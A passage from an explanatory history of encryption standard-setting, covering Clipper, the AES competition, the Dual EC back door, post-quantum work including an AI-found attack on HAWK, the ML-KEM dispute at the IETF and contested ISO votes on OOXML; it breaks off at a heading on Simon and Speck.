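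In 1984 President Reagan issued a directive that put the Defense Department in charge of protecting government communications related to national security and gave the NSA a central role. The Bureau kept responsibility for the private sector, with the NSA advising it. Many members of Congress distrusted military involvement in civilian computers, and the Commerce Department wanted its authority back. After what the NSA's history calls a "behind-the-scenes brawl" between the two agencies, Congress passed the Computer Security Act of 1987, which Representative Jack Brooks of Texas had promoted.

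The Act made the Bureau, soon renamed NIST, responsible for writing security standards for unclassified federal computers, including encryption standards, while the NSA kept responsibility for classified systems. This gave NIST legal authority in a field where the NSA, by its own account, had previously operated "with complete freedom". But the congressional hearings showed how far ahead the NSA was technically, and the Act required NIST to draw on the NSA's advice where appropriate.

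In 1989 NIST and the NSA signed a memorandum of understanding that brought the NSA back into the process. It created a working group of three people from each agency to review security techniques for sensitive federal data before NIST made them public, and to check that they were consistent with national security. With half the seats, the NSA could delay a standard it disliked before outsiders knew it existed. The law had changed who signed the standards, but NIST still had only a small group working on cryptography and generally relied on the NSA to judge a cipher's strength.

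### The Clipper chip

The NSA supplied the next standard almost complete. In 1992 AT&T announced a device that encrypted telephone calls with DES, and officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps. The NSA hurriedly designed an alternative, and the government persuaded AT&T to adopt it by promising to buy many of the devices. The White House announced this alternative, the Clipper chip, on 16 April 1993. It contained an NSA cipher called Skipjack, which had an 80-bit key and a secret design. NIST issued the accompanying Escrowed Encryption Standard in 1994.

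Key escrow means that a third party keeps a copy of a key, or the means of recovering it. Blaze (2011), in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*, describes how Clipper did this:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own permanent key. Two government agencies each held one part of that key, and neither part was of any use alone.
2. For every call, the two telephones agreed on a temporary key and used it to encrypt the conversation.
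3. The chip also sent an access field, which contained its serial number and a copy of the temporary key, locked with the chip's permanent key. The chip at the other end refused to decrypt anything until it had received a valid field.
4. Investigators with a court order could intercept the field, read the serial number, ask both agencies for their parts of the permanent key, and use it to recover the temporary key and the conversation.

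The government had some leverage over manufacturers because US law treated encryption products as munitions, and companies needed an arms export licence to sell strong encryption abroad. Officials offered to let companies export Clipper products freely.

Public comments on the draft standard were overwhelmingly against it. Academic cryptographers objected to a cipher they could not examine, and some argued that any access system weakened security. Manufacturers feared that nobody abroad would buy equipment that the US government could unlock, and they did not want to make separate versions for different countries. Other critics asked who would protect the store of keys, and why a criminal would choose a telephone that the police could tap. Law enforcement and intelligence officials supported the standard because they did not want to lose wiretaps that a judge had authorised.

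To address the worry about Skipjack, the government let five outside experts study it. They reported no significant risk that a shortcut would break it, but changed few minds. When the NSA published Skipjack in 1998, cryptographers considered it a strong 80-bit cipher, but secrecy had again kept the agency from getting credit for a sound design.

The access system was less sound. The NSA lent a related device to Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's Bell Laboratories, and allowed him to publish whatever he found. In 1994 he showed that the chips checked the access field too weakly. A modified device could send a field that passed the check but was useless to investigators, and still use Skipjack to communicate with ordinary Clipper equipment. AT&T was selling the system, and some of its executives were unhappy, but the laboratory's managers defended Blaze's right to publish.

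In its reply, NIST (1994) said that the government's "basic design objective" had been met and stressed that companies could choose whether to use the technology. This was a weak answer, because the system worked for users who obeyed its rules and investigators needed it mainly for users who would not.

Blaze thinks Clipper would have failed even without his paper. Clipper required special hardware at a time when software could encrypt almost for free, and AT&T's telephone device, at over $1,000, was the only full product any company made with it. The government relaxed its export rules around the end of the 1990s, and by 2001 it had virtually abandoned key escrow.

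The government was more honest about Clipper than it had been about the DES key. It announced that it wanted access and let people object, so Clipper was mostly an open policy choice. The proposal still damaged NIST, which was part of a department meant to promote American exports but had endorsed a product that American exporters didn't want. Some people began to ask whether NIST should write encryption standards at all.

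### The AES competition

NIST needed a successor to DES and doubted that anyone would trust another government design. Triple DES was available but slow, because it ran DES three times. In January 1997, after consulting the NSA, which did not object, NIST announced an open competition in which anyone could submit a design or publish attacks on the candidates.

These were the main steps. The dates and counts come from Smid and from *Report on the Development of the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES)* (Nechvatal, Barker and colleagues, 2001), which explains NIST's choice.

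| Date | Step | Response |
|---|---|---|
| January 1997 | NIST publishes draft criteria for comment | 73 people attend a workshop on them in April |
| September 1997 | NIST calls for designs | 21 submissions, of which 15 are complete, from 12 countries |
| August 1998 | First conference, in California | 200 people question the designers |
| March 1999 | Second conference, in Rome | 180 people from 20 countries discuss the attacks so far |
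| August 1999 | NIST names five finalists | The public sends 136 sets of comments by May 2000 |
| April 2000 | Third conference, in New York | 230 people attend, and speakers present 24 papers |
| October 2000 | NIST chooses Rijndael, by two Belgians, and publishes its reasons | |
| December 2001 | NIST issues the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) | |

The call required each team to submit a full specification, working code and its own analysis of known attacks. Each cipher had to use a 128-bit block and support keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Participants at the April workshop had pressed for longer keys, so this time the public had a say in key length before anyone submitted a cipher. NIST ranked security above cost and convenience, and it wanted the winner to be free to use worldwide.

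Few academics had come to the workshop on NIST's campus, so NIST held the later meetings alongside cryptography conferences that academics already attended. NIST had no money to pay them, but they took part for the prestige and publications, since a successful attack on a candidate made a good paper. By the Rome meeting, researchers had claimed attacks on five of the fifteen designs. Export controls were a nuisance because foreign reviewers could at first receive NIST's test software only if they promised to restrict it to personal use.

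NIST asked the audience in Rome which designs should go forward. The five most popular became the finalists, although NIST treated the vote as unofficial. In New York each finalist team named its favorite rival, and the other four all chose Rijndael, provided that it had more rounds. NIST did not change the number of rounds, and it praised Rijndael's consistently good performance on everything from smart cards to large computers.

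Companies adopted AES quickly. In *NIST goes public to keep federal secrets* (Jackson, 2001), Edward Roback of NIST said that vendors "all want to be first" and contrasted their attitude with the "crypto escapades" of the Clipper years. By 2021 NIST had validated more than 5,770 AES products, compared with fewer than 700 DES products over thirty years.

### Where hidden influence remained possible

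NIST published the criteria first, which made it hard to repeat the shortening of the DES key. Anyone who wanted a shorter key would have had to argue for it in public, before knowing which cipher it would weaken. Foreign entries also helped. The NSA had worked on DES with a single American company under a security clearance, and would have had much less influence over two Belgian cryptographers who had to explain their design choices to hundreds of rivals. NIST also heard a rumour that Europeans expected IBM to win because it was NIST's old partner. Because NIST published its reasons, losing teams could check the decision against them.

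The final choice still lay with a small team of NIST staff. They considered scoring the finalists by formula but decided against it because people would have disputed the weights. That was reasonable, but it left room for judgement, and therefore for quiet persuasion. Smid writes that the NSA's comments carried great weight with NIST. Some of that advice was public, including the agency's report on how the finalists performed in hardware, which NIST released in May 2000.

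During the AES competition, NIST worried that the NSA might report a classified weakness in a candidate, which would force NIST to reject the design without saying why. The two agencies discussed this and found no good answer, but the case never arose. The NSA might also have known of a weakness and said nothing. Public attempts to break the candidates could not rule this out, since IBM and the NSA had known about differential cryptanalysis for well over a decade before academics published it. The risk was smaller by the time of AES because far more people were studying ciphers openly. In 2003 the US government also approved AES for its own secret and top secret information, which it would hardly have done if the NSA knew of a serious flaw.

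NIST also worried that the contest would look rigged if an NSA entry won. The NSA did not enter, though it later promoted two ciphers of its own, Simon and Speck, at ISO. NIST has since used competitions to choose a hash function, which produces a short fingerprint of a file, and encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. But the AES competition tested only the cipher, which is useless if an attacker can predict its keys. NIST held no competition for the random number generators that produce those keys.

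## The NSA's random number generator in a NIST standard, 2004 to 2026

In June 2006 NIST published a standard, Special Publication 800-90, with four methods of generating random numbers for encryption. One of them, Dual EC, came from the NSA with two constants that could have let the agency predict the generator's output. Researchers explained the risk publicly in 2007, but NIST kept Dual EC in the standard until after newspapers reported on leaked NSA documents in 2013.

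### Why encryption needs unpredictable numbers

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers each pick a secret number and use these numbers to agree on a key. An eavesdropper who can guess either number can work out the key, however strong the cipher is.

Computers get a little real randomness from physical events such as the timing of keystrokes. A pseudorandom number generator uses it to produce as many numbers as the software needs. The generator keeps a secret number, called its state, from which it calculates each output and then the next state. The method is public, so anyone who learns the state can predict all the later outputs.

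In *Dual EC*, a history of the affair, Bernstein, Lange and Niederhagen (2015) explain that computers send some of a generator's outputs openly when they set up a secure connection and use others as secrets. A safe generator must therefore make it practically impossible to work out its internal state from an output.

### The back door in small numbers

Dual EC uses two public constants, P and Q. A toy version works in ordinary arithmetic modulo 23, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. For example, 5³ is 125, which leaves a remainder of 10.

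Suppose the designer chooses Q = 5 and a secret number e = 3, and calculates P = 5³ = 10. The designer publishes P and Q but keeps e. A user's generator whose state is 7 then does two calculations:

- output: 5⁷ = 17
- next state: 10⁷ = 14

The user sends 17 over the network and keeps 14 secret. But the designer can raise 17 to the power of e and get 17³ = 14, which is the user's new state. This works because the order of the powers makes no difference:

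(5⁷)³ = (5³)⁷ = 10⁷

From 14 the designer can calculate the next output, 5¹⁴ = 13, and every output after that.

In the toy version, anybody can find e by trying different powers of 5 until one gives 10. The real Dual EC prevents this by using points on an elliptic curve, which are pairs of coordinates that satisfy an equation and can be added together by a special rule. Instead of raising a number to the power of s, it adds together s copies of a point. The secret relationship becomes P = eQ, and the attack works as before because e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP. The numbers are at least 256 bits long, and nobody knows a practical way to find e from P and Q on an ordinary computer.

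The real generator also drops 16 bits from the first coordinate of the point sQ before outputting it, so an attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities to recover the full coordinate. A computer can do that very quickly. If the generator dropped many more bits, the attack would become impractical.

Bernstein and colleagues describe tests that they and others ran in 2014 on software that offered Dual EC. The testers didn't know e for the NSA's constants, so they substituted their own P and Q. On a cluster of 16 processors, they needed less than three seconds to break a connection that used one version of BSAFE, a software library sold by RSA Security. Another version took about an hour, and Microsoft's library took between one and three hours.

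### Warnings during the drafting

NIST and the NSA first worked on random numbers in X9, a committee that writes American standards for the financial industry. Outsiders had to pay for its documents, so few academics read them. The NSA contributed a generator called Dual EC, which was thousands of times slower than the alternatives. Its supporters argued that it was worth having because its security rested on a well-known mathematical problem.

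In October 2004 John Kelsey, one of the standard's two NIST authors, asked a colleague on the committee, Don Johnson, where Q came from. Johnson replied that Q was in essence the public key for a random private key, which is what an attacker would need. He added that someone could have generated Q in a way that left no such key, but "NSA kyboshed this idea" and had told him not to discuss it publicly. Kelsey later said he had not seen why this mattered.

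Others understood the problem within months. In January 2005, two researchers at Certicom, a Canadian encryption company, applied for a patent describing how to use the back door and how to avoid it. Niels Ferguson of Microsoft raised the issue with X9 the same year. The NSA answered that it had generated the constants P and Q in a secure, classified way and wanted existing devices that used them to qualify for government certification.

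The committee compromised by letting users generate their own constants. But the standard advised against doing so, and NIST would certify only products that included the NSA's constants. Kelsey's *800-90 and Dual EC DRBG* says that, as far as NIST knows, nobody ever generated their own.

Academics found a second flaw in 2006. Kristian Gjøsteen in Norway, and then Berry Schoenmakers and Andrey Sidorenko in the Netherlands, showed that Dual EC's output was biased, like that of a loaded die. NIST could have fixed this by dropping more bits from each output, which would also have closed the back door. Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten wrote in the visiting committee's (VCAT's) 2014 review of the affair, *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process*, that the NSA said the fix was unnecessary and NIST accepted this.

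The United States also took the generator to ISO. Nineteen of the 24 countries that voted in 2003 approved a draft ISO standard without Dual EC. The US national body objected to the whole document and attached a 153-page replacement based on the X9 draft. ISO's 2005 standard included Dual EC.

In March 2007 NIST issued a revision that added a step to the calculation. The 2006 version let users mix additional data into the state, which often defeated the back door by accident. The new step restored the back door. Its official purpose was to protect earlier numbers if somebody stole the state, but Bernstein and colleagues argue that a simpler change would have done this better without helping an attacker.

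At a conference that August, Ferguson and his Microsoft colleague Dan Shumow showed how someone who knew e could predict the output. They did not accuse the NSA of knowing e. When the security writer Bruce Schneier drew attention to the problem in November, NIST replied that it had no evidence that anyone had the secret numbers and that it would not withdraw the algorithm.

After this, most cryptographers assumed that nobody would use Dual EC, but NIST certified more than 50 products that included it, and it was the default generator in RSA's BSAFE. In December 2013 Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that made Dual EC the default. RSA denied that it had knowingly put a flawed generator into its products.

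### What is proved and what is inferred

In September 2013 the *New York Times*, ProPublica and the *Guardian* reported on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor. One described a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption and influence standards. According to the *Times*, internal memos appeared to confirm that the NSA had engineered the flaw in Dual EC and called its campaign to get the standard adopted internationally "a challenge in finesse". Within days, NIST told people to stop using the generator. It removed Dual EC from a draft revision of the standard in April 2014 and published the final version in June 2015, according to Project Bullrun's *Dual EC DRBG*.

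The mathematics proves that a back door was possible, and the 2014 tests showed that it would have worked on real software. Kelsey's account establishes that the constants came from the NSA. But nobody has published the value of e, so the claim that the agency kept it is an inference.

In Physics World's *Standards lab overlooked spy agency’s cryptography ‘back door’, say scientists* (2014), Richard George, a former NSA cryptographer, denied that the agency knew the relationship between P and Q. He said that they were random and that he had been told they came from the same system that made the US government's own keys. In the same article, NIST's chief cybersecurity adviser, Donna Dodson, said that NIST still did not know whether the weakness was deliberate. Felten thought it highly likely that it was. Steven Lipner of Microsoft, who took part in the same review, saw no clear sign in NIST's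 account that either agency had deliberately tried to weaken the algorithm.

The case against the NSA is strong even without e. If the agency had not kept e, it would have had little reason to stop Johnson from discussing a Q that everyone could trust, or to oppose dropping a few more bits. George has also said the NSA expected nobody else to use such an ugly and slow generator, which is hard to reconcile with the reported payment to RSA.

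There is much less reason to think that NIST knew. Felten concluded that its staff had acted in good faith. Bart Preneel, a Belgian cryptographer on the same panel, called NIST negligent but did not have enough information to say whether it was complicit.

Felten also warned that the design exposed users to people other than the NSA, because a vendor or a dishonest employee could install constants of their own. Something similar had already happened at Juniper Networks, which makes network equipment. In December 2015 Juniper announced that it had found unauthorised code in the software of its NetScreen firewalls. The firewalls used Dual EC with a Q chosen by Juniper, and outside researchers found that somebody had replaced that Q in 2012. Whoever chose the new Q could have decrypted customers' private network traffic.

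### NIST's diagnosis

NIST examined its own conduct and presented the results to outside experts in May 2014. It gave four causes, which Kelsey later summarised in a talk to cryptographers, *Dual EC DRBG and NIST Crypto Process Review*.

Most importantly, NIST relied on the NSA for expertise it lacked, since nobody on its staff specialised in elliptic curves. In one internal draft, Kelsey marked the passage on Dual EC as "the limit of my competence" and asked for help from, among others, "one of the NSA guys". NIST's staff were also short of time and concentrated on the generators they had contributed.

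The editing group was insular, and ignored or played down outside criticism. By this stage most of the people doing the work were NIST and NSA employees. Dual EC also had an advocate inside the group, and was supported by the argument that existing products should be able to meet the standard. Felten noted that committees that work by compromise will often accept what one determined member wants if it seems harmless. X9 accepted Dual EC in this way, and NIST then copied much of X9's work into its own standard, although it was supposed to exercise its own judgement.

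Poor records made all this worse. Each author handled comments in their own way, and NIST later had trouble finding old drafts, minutes and analyses. Gjøsteen's paper, for example, is missing from the collection of public comments that NIST put online in 2014. The paper had arrived after the deadline, but NIST acted on other late comments.

NIST's staff also told the experts that NIST had asked whether the algorithm had a back door, when it should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could have one. The second question is much easier to answer because it doesn't require an opinion about the NSA's honesty.

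### The visiting committee's review

In February 2014, NIST's director, Patrick Gallagher, asked the visiting committee to review the agency's work on encryption. The committee appointed seven experts, including Felten, Lipner, Preneel and the internet pioneer Vint Cerf. Federal law on advisory committees prevented them from writing a joint report, so each wrote their own.

The experts worked quickly and did not see everything. The NSA was still reviewing its correspondence with NIST before release, and nobody from the NSA came to the experts' one full-day meeting. The visiting committee adopted its report on 14 July. According to VCAT's *Minutes of the July 14, 2014, Meeting* (2014), the committee asked NIST to respond to each expert's recommendations as well as the committee's own.

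The table gives the main recommendations and the answers that NIST sent back to the committee.

| Recommendation | NIST's answer |
|---|---|
| Make the process open and keep proper records | Publish all comments on drafts, including the NSA's, unless the law forbids it; follow seven steps for each standard, from identifying the need to retiring it |
| Hire more cryptographers and use outside experts | Spend an extra $6 million on cryptography and related work, inside and outside NIST |
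| Be able to assess the NSA's advice and reject it | Review and revise the written agreement between the two agencies |
| Use open competitions where appropriate | Hold them where experts do not yet agree on the best approach, bearing in mind that they are slow and expensive |
| Consider whether participants can appeal | Allow appeals about whether NIST followed its procedures, but not about the technical content |
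| Publish evaluations of new standards | Release available analyses unless there is a legal obstacle |
| Generate new elliptic curves in public to replace those the NSA had chosen for digital signatures | Ask for comments on the existing curves and hold a workshop in June 2015 |

NIST also changed how it names authors. The NSA had helped write SP 800-90 but appeared only in the acknowledgements, so readers could not tell how large its role was. Kelsey said future documents would list every co-author and identify anything the NSA contributed. NIST would adopt the NSA's designs only after public analysis. It encouraged the agency to take new ciphers such as Simon and Speck to conferences and standards bodies, including ISO, where many delegates distrusted them.

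NIST set out its new procedures in NISTIR 7977. The first draft, from February 2014, consisted mostly of principles, and a second draft in early 2015 added detail. The final version was Regenscheid's *NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2016).

Publishing the comments is probably the most useful procedural change. Under the new rules NIST would have had to answer Gjøsteen in public, and other cryptographers could have judged whether the answer made sense. The right of appeal is much weaker. A critic could appeal because NIST had ignored a comment about bias, but not because NIST had considered the comment and reached a bad conclusion. Without this limit, a company could use technical appeals to delay any standard it disliked, but the limit also means that the quality of a decision still depends on NIST's staff.

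The reforms also left the NSA with a formal role. Federal law required NIST to consult the NSA, and the 2010 agreement between the agencies kept their joint working group. Representative Alan Grayson proposed removing the legal requirement, but the visiting committee asked only that NIST review the requirement and seek changes where it hindered NIST's work.

Kelsey said the new procedures might help prevent another Dual EC, but "mostly they're not enough". He had more confidence in a change of culture at NIST, more independent expertise and a very different relationship with the NSA, which he said had already begun. He also wanted NIST to recognise that well-funded attackers might take part in writing standards. His view seems right, because almost every fact that should have led NIST to reject Dual EC was available to its staff in 2006. They trusted the people who had supplied the algorithm,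 so they didn't act on those facts.

### The post-quantum competition and HAWK

NIST's largest project since then has been to choose encryption that will withstand quantum computers, which could break most of the public-key methods now in use. It held an open competition, as it had for AES. *Update on the NIST standardization of Additional Signature Schemes* (Regenscheid, 2023) reports that NIST received 82 submissions in 2017, accepted 69 as candidates and announced its first selections in 2022. Researchers broke several candidates during the competition, including SIKE, which they broke in an hour on a laptop.

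In 2022 NIST asked for more digital signature schemes, which let a recipient check who sent a message and whether anyone has altered it. Liu (2025), writing for NIST in *reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, encouraged researchers to attack the candidates. Nine reached the third round in May 2026, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*. One was HAWK, a fast scheme based on a relatively new mathematical problem. Mattsson and Apon (2026), in *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates*, discussed NIST's earlier statement that the main challenge for HAWK would be to understand its novel assumptions better.

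On 28 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found. According to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), the work took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The researcher who supervised it was not an expert in this kind of cryptography and mostly gave advice on managing the project.

HAWK's security depends on how hard it is to find a hidden relationship between two lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice would make the relationship easier to find, but had not found a symmetry an attacker could use. Claude found one, and the resulting attack roughly halved the scheme's effective key strength. For a small practice version, the estimated work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, and Anthropic's program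 could recover a working key in under four hours on a large server. The versions intended for real use remained impractical to break.

Anthropic had shown the attack to HAWK's designers in June. The designers withdrew the scheme on 29 July, the day after publication. According to The Hacker News (2026), they said the obvious repairs, such as doubling the parameters, would make HAWK uncompetitive.

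Eight years passed between Ferguson's warning to X9 about Dual EC and NIST's advice to stop using the generator. HAWK's specification was public, its designers had provided a weakened version for people to attack, and anyone could run Anthropic's program to see whether it worked. No government agency was using devices that depended on HAWK, and its designers accepted the result. NIST therefore did not have to reject an algorithm that a powerful partner wanted to keep, which had been the difficulty in 2006.

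The case also shows how much a public review can miss, since HAWK had survived two rounds and two years of expert scrutiny. The cryptographer Matthew Green, on his blog Cryptography Engineering (2026), described the attack as a more thorough use of well-known tools, with no fundamentally new mathematics, and thought HAWK had had a real chance of becoming a standard. Easier analysis of this kind should make it harder to hide a weakness in a published design, at least if the weakness is mathematical. It would not have helped much with Dual EC, because researchers had already found the weakness and NIST left it in.

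### The dispute over ML-KEM

One winner of the post-quantum competition was ML-KEM, a method for two computers to agree on a secret key. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, has argued since 2025 about how to use it in TLS, the protocol that protects web connections. Most software that uses ML-KEM combines it with an older elliptic-curve method, so an attacker has to break both. The NSA supports a draft that would specify ML-KEM alone.

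Opponents see no good reason to drop the older method and use ML-KEM alone. Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, argues that combining the two adds only 32 bytes and less than a millisecond, and cites a formal analysis that found the combination covered every weakness of ML-KEM alone. The older method protects users against ordinary computers if somebody finds a flaw in ML-KEM, as researchers did in SIKE and HAWK. Some critics also distrust the NSA's motives. Williams (2025), in *NSA up to their old tricks*, points out that the agency's purchasing rules can force vendors to adopt an option that the IETF calls voluntary.

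Supporters reply that the draft does not tell anyone to drop the second method. Dukhovni (2026), answering Lee on the same mailing list, notes that the document would be informational and the official registry would mark the option as not recommended. He adds that people who choose ML-KEM alone need a stable description of how to use it. Daniel Apon, who worked on ML-KEM's standardisation at NIST, also asked the working group to go ahead. A single method means less code to write and check. Some critics had feared that ML-KEM alone would expose the output of a bad random number generator, which attackers needed to exploit Dual EC. According to another reply on the list, however, TLS already sends random values openly in simpler places.

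The chairs of an IETF working group judge whether there is rough consensus, meaning broad agreement after discussion of the objections, rather than counting votes. In April 2025 the chairs found enough support to adopt the draft as a working document. Daniel Bernstein, one of the historians of Dual EC, appealed, and the IETF steering group upheld the chairs' decision. But a call for final comments that ended in November 2025 produced no consensus to publish the text as it stood, according to the IETF's *WG Last Call*.

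After two more such calls, the steering group asked the whole IETF for comments on 30 July 2026, with a deadline of 13 August. At that point the draft needed only the steering group's approval for publication, according to *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026).

The opponents have the better technical argument for ordinary users, who gain almost nothing by giving up a safeguard that adds little overhead. But ML-KEM, unlike Dual EC, has survived years of public attempts to break it and has no unexplained constants that could hide a secret like e. The NSA's position is also known this time, and anyone can argue with it on a public mailing list. The agency's main advantage is its influence over what the US government buys, which none of NIST's reforms was designed to limit.

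## Contested votes at ISO, 2007 to 2018

At ISO, unlike at the IETF, countries make the final decision on a standard by vote. In 2008 they approved a document format that Microsoft wanted, despite complaints that the company's partners had packed several national committees. In 2018 they rejected two ciphers from the NSA. Both proposals went through Joint Technical Committee 1 (JTC 1), which ISO runs with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and which also covers AI.

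### From study period to publication

A new security standard normally begins with a study period, when national bodies comment on whether it is needed and sound. If there is enough support, experts write a working draft and revise it at meetings every six months. The text then goes out for votes as a committee draft, as a draft international standard and sometimes once more as a final draft. The whole process takes three to four years or longer, according to a British delegate writing in Newcastle University's *ISO/IEC SC 27, NSA, Shrimp and Crab*.

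Experts in a working group are supposed to settle matters by consensus, without voting. Once the text leaves the group, each national body has one vote. National bodies that sign up as participating members of a committee have to vote, and their votes carry extra weight. Others can vote on a draft international standard.

The rules define consensus as general agreement without sustained opposition on important matters from any significant interest, after an effort to reconcile the different views. When officials doubt whether a committee draft has consensus, they may treat approval by two-thirds of the votes as enough. A draft international standard passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Neither count includes abstentions.

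These rules push countries without experts towards a yes or an abstention. A participating member that fails to vote on such a draft drops to observer status, according to ISO (2020). A member that votes no has to give technical reasons, as ABC News reported in *Voting Continues on Microsoft's OOXML*, but a member that votes yes does not have to explain its vote. Ashur and Luykx write in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck* that objectors had to contact countries one by one because many would otherwise approve automatically. Abstentions also help a draft's sponsor by reducing the number of votes it has to win.

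JTC 1 had its own version of the rules during both disputes. ISO and IEC planned to replace it with a single rulebook on 5 October 2026, according to ISO/IEC JTC 1's *2026 Q2 Newsletter* (2026).

### Microsoft takes the fast track

Office Open XML (OOXML) is the format in which Word, Excel and PowerPoint save files. ISO already had a standard for such documents, the OpenDocument Format, which IBM and other Microsoft rivals supported. An ISO label was worth money because some governments wanted to buy software that used a standard format.

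Microsoft first took OOXML to Ecma International, an industry association, where a committee that included Apple, Intel and the British Library worked on it. In December 2006 Ecma submitted it to JTC 1 under the fast-track procedure, which lets certain outside organisations present a finished text as a draft international standard and skip the stages in which ISO's own experts would write and revise it. National bodies had 30 days to report contradictions with existing standards, then five months to assess about 6,000 pages.

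The vote closed on 2 September 2007, and the format failed both tests. Participating members cast 17 votes in favour (53%) and 15 against, with 9 abstentions, according to Updegrove's *Microsoft Fails to Gain Approval for OOXML* (2007). Among all national bodies that voted, 26% were against. Updegrove, a standards blogger, was a persistent critic of the format, but his tally agrees with the official result. National bodies also submitted 3,500 comments, and the rules let them reconsider their votes after a meeting to address the comments.

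### Packing the committees

In Sweden, a small company could join the national working group for 15,000 kronor (then about $2,000) plus a 2,000-kronor membership fee, according to The Local's *Microsoft accused of buying Swedish votes* (2007). *Controversy Mars Swedish OOXML Vote* (McNevin, 2007) reported that the number of voting members rose from 9 to 34 in the two weeks before the Swedish vote. Many of the newcomers were Microsoft partners, and some signed up as the meeting began. The Register's *Microsoft accused of ballot stuffing in standards vote* (2007) gave the result as 25 in favour, 6 against and 3 abstentions. A Microsoft employee had emailed partners to say they should join and vote yes, and had offered them "market assistance" in return.

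Microsoft replied in *Open XML*, a post on its website, that the employee had broken company policy, had written to only two partners and had told both within hours to ignore the message. The company also pointed out that the rules allowed late joining and that its opponents did it too. IBM had called many of the same firms to ask them to vote no, and Google had joined the Swedish institute late. The institute confirmed that both sides had recruited at the last minute.

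Sweden annulled its OpenXML vote days later and abstained. The official reason, according to Linux Pro Magazine's *Swedish OpenXML Vote Declared Invalid*, was that one participant had voted twice. The institute had no rule against many allies joining suddenly, so without the double vote it might have had no grounds to annul the result.

Other national committees also grew. Italy's went from 4 members to 85, and Portugal's gained 12 shortly before its vote, according to Linux Magazine's *Microsoft’s Behavior in OOXML Proceedings to Undergo Investigation by EU Commission*. At the international level, JTC 1 went from 30 participating members to 41 in six months, according to Computerworld's *Critics*. Nine of the eleven newcomers voted for OOXML, Ecuador voted against it, and Trinidad and Tobago abstained. Without the eleven newcomers, approval among participating members would have been 8 of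 22 votes, or 36%.

The campaign group Electronic Frontier Finland found that countries with worse corruption scores were more likely to approve the format without reservations, according to EDRi's *Reactions on the ISO voting procedures* (2007). This is weak evidence of bribery, because these countries also tend to have fewer specialists who could write comments, and the rules already encourage them to vote yes without comments.

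Some of the newcomers soon lost interest. The subcommittee on document formats needed responses from half of its participating members to decide anything. Eight of the eleven newcomers did not vote in a later ballot that Updegrove examined in *Name’n and Shame’n Where the Credit is Due*, and the subcommittee's other work stalled. Rick Jelliffe, a standards specialist who defended ISO, answered that many countries that had joined earlier, including opponents of OOXML, did not vote either. He blamed members who cared about only one issue, which fits the figures better than blaming Microsoft's supporters alone.

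### The Norwegian vote and final approval

Delegates met in Geneva for five days in February 2008. Officials had merged the 3,500 comments into just over 1,000 issues, still far too many to discuss. According to South Africa, the delegates discussed only 67 of Ecma's 1,027 responses and settled most of the others in blanket votes. National bodies then had 30 days to change their positions.

Norway had voted no in 2007. On 28 March 2008, the day before the deadline, its committee met to decide whether to switch to yes. Nineteen members opposed the change and five supported it, according to an account in Updegrove's *OOXML Woes Continue as Norway Files Protest with ISO* (2008). The staff of Standard Norge, the national body, switched the vote anyway. Steve Pepper, who had chaired the committee for 13 years, said in Joho the Blog's *Norwegians take to the street to protest ISO standard* (2008)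 that the staff considered 80% too little for consensus and sent almost everyone out of the room.

Standard Norge said ISO approval would lead to improvements in the format. Its supporters also claimed that the Geneva meeting had dealt with most of the twelve comments attached to Norway's no vote. An article in digi.no denied this. Pepper protested to ISO, and Venn, Aas and colleagues (2008), nineteen committee members in all, wrote to confirm his account. Thirteen of the committee's 23 members resigned that September, according to iTnews' *Norway ISO members walk out over OOXML*. They complained that the staff had given more weight to 37 identical letters from Microsoft partners than to their own experts. Standard Norge had treated the lack of consensus as permission to decide for itself, but the lack of consensus for changing the existing vote was at least as good a reason to keep it.

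ISO announced that OOXML had passed both tests in the final count, with 75% of the participating members' votes in favour and 14% of all votes against. BetaNews' *ISO certifies MS Office Open XML, just barely, with 75% approval* (2008) listed 24 countries in favour, which at 75% means eight against. If Norway had stuck to its no, approval would have been 72%, still enough. Removing all eleven newcomers would have left 16 votes in favour and at most eight against, which is at least two-thirds, so neither irregularity decided the result by itself. But the format would have failed if Norway and any two other supporters had voted no, and there were complaints about how several of the supporters had reached their decisions.

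### The appeals and ISO's defence

Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed. South Africa objected that large multinational companies could influence many national bodies and produce block votes that overrode other countries' legitimate concerns. Venezuela complained that members had received too much material in too little time. Several of the four also said ISO had never shown them the revised text.

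In a memorandum reproduced in Groklaw's *OOXML Appeals*, the heads of ISO and IEC recommended dropping all four appeals. They said that officials had followed JTC 1's rules and that the Geneva delegates had approved the voting method by 29 votes to none. They accepted that nobody had released the revised text but called this irrelevant, because under the rules national bodies were to vote on the original draft and the agreed changes. They answered the complaint about time by saying that each national body had been free to vote no.

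An appeal against OOXML needed the support of two-thirds of the members of the management boards to go forward, and none received it, according to the official announcement in Updegrove's *ISO and IEC Reject OOXML Appeals* (2008). Opponents who had just lost a vote therefore needed a large majority to have their complaint examined.

Microsoft's case was stronger on the outcome than on the methods. In *Ecma Office Open XML Document Format Appears to Win Approval* (2008), the company pointed to 14 months of review and 86% support. The review did change the text, and countries could reasonably want a public description of a format in which people had already saved billions of files. But the argument that IBM also recruited allies does not help ISO, because if both sides can buy seats on a committee, its vote measures which side recruited more companies.

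The pressure here was mainly commercial. The case matters for political independence because ISO counted the votes carefully but left each country to decide how to cast its own. Geir Isene, a Norwegian software executive, asked ISO to set and enforce rules for how national bodies reach their decisions. Without such rules, a government that owns its national body, as many do, could tell the staff how to vote without having to recruit anyone.

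### The NSA proposes Simon and Speck

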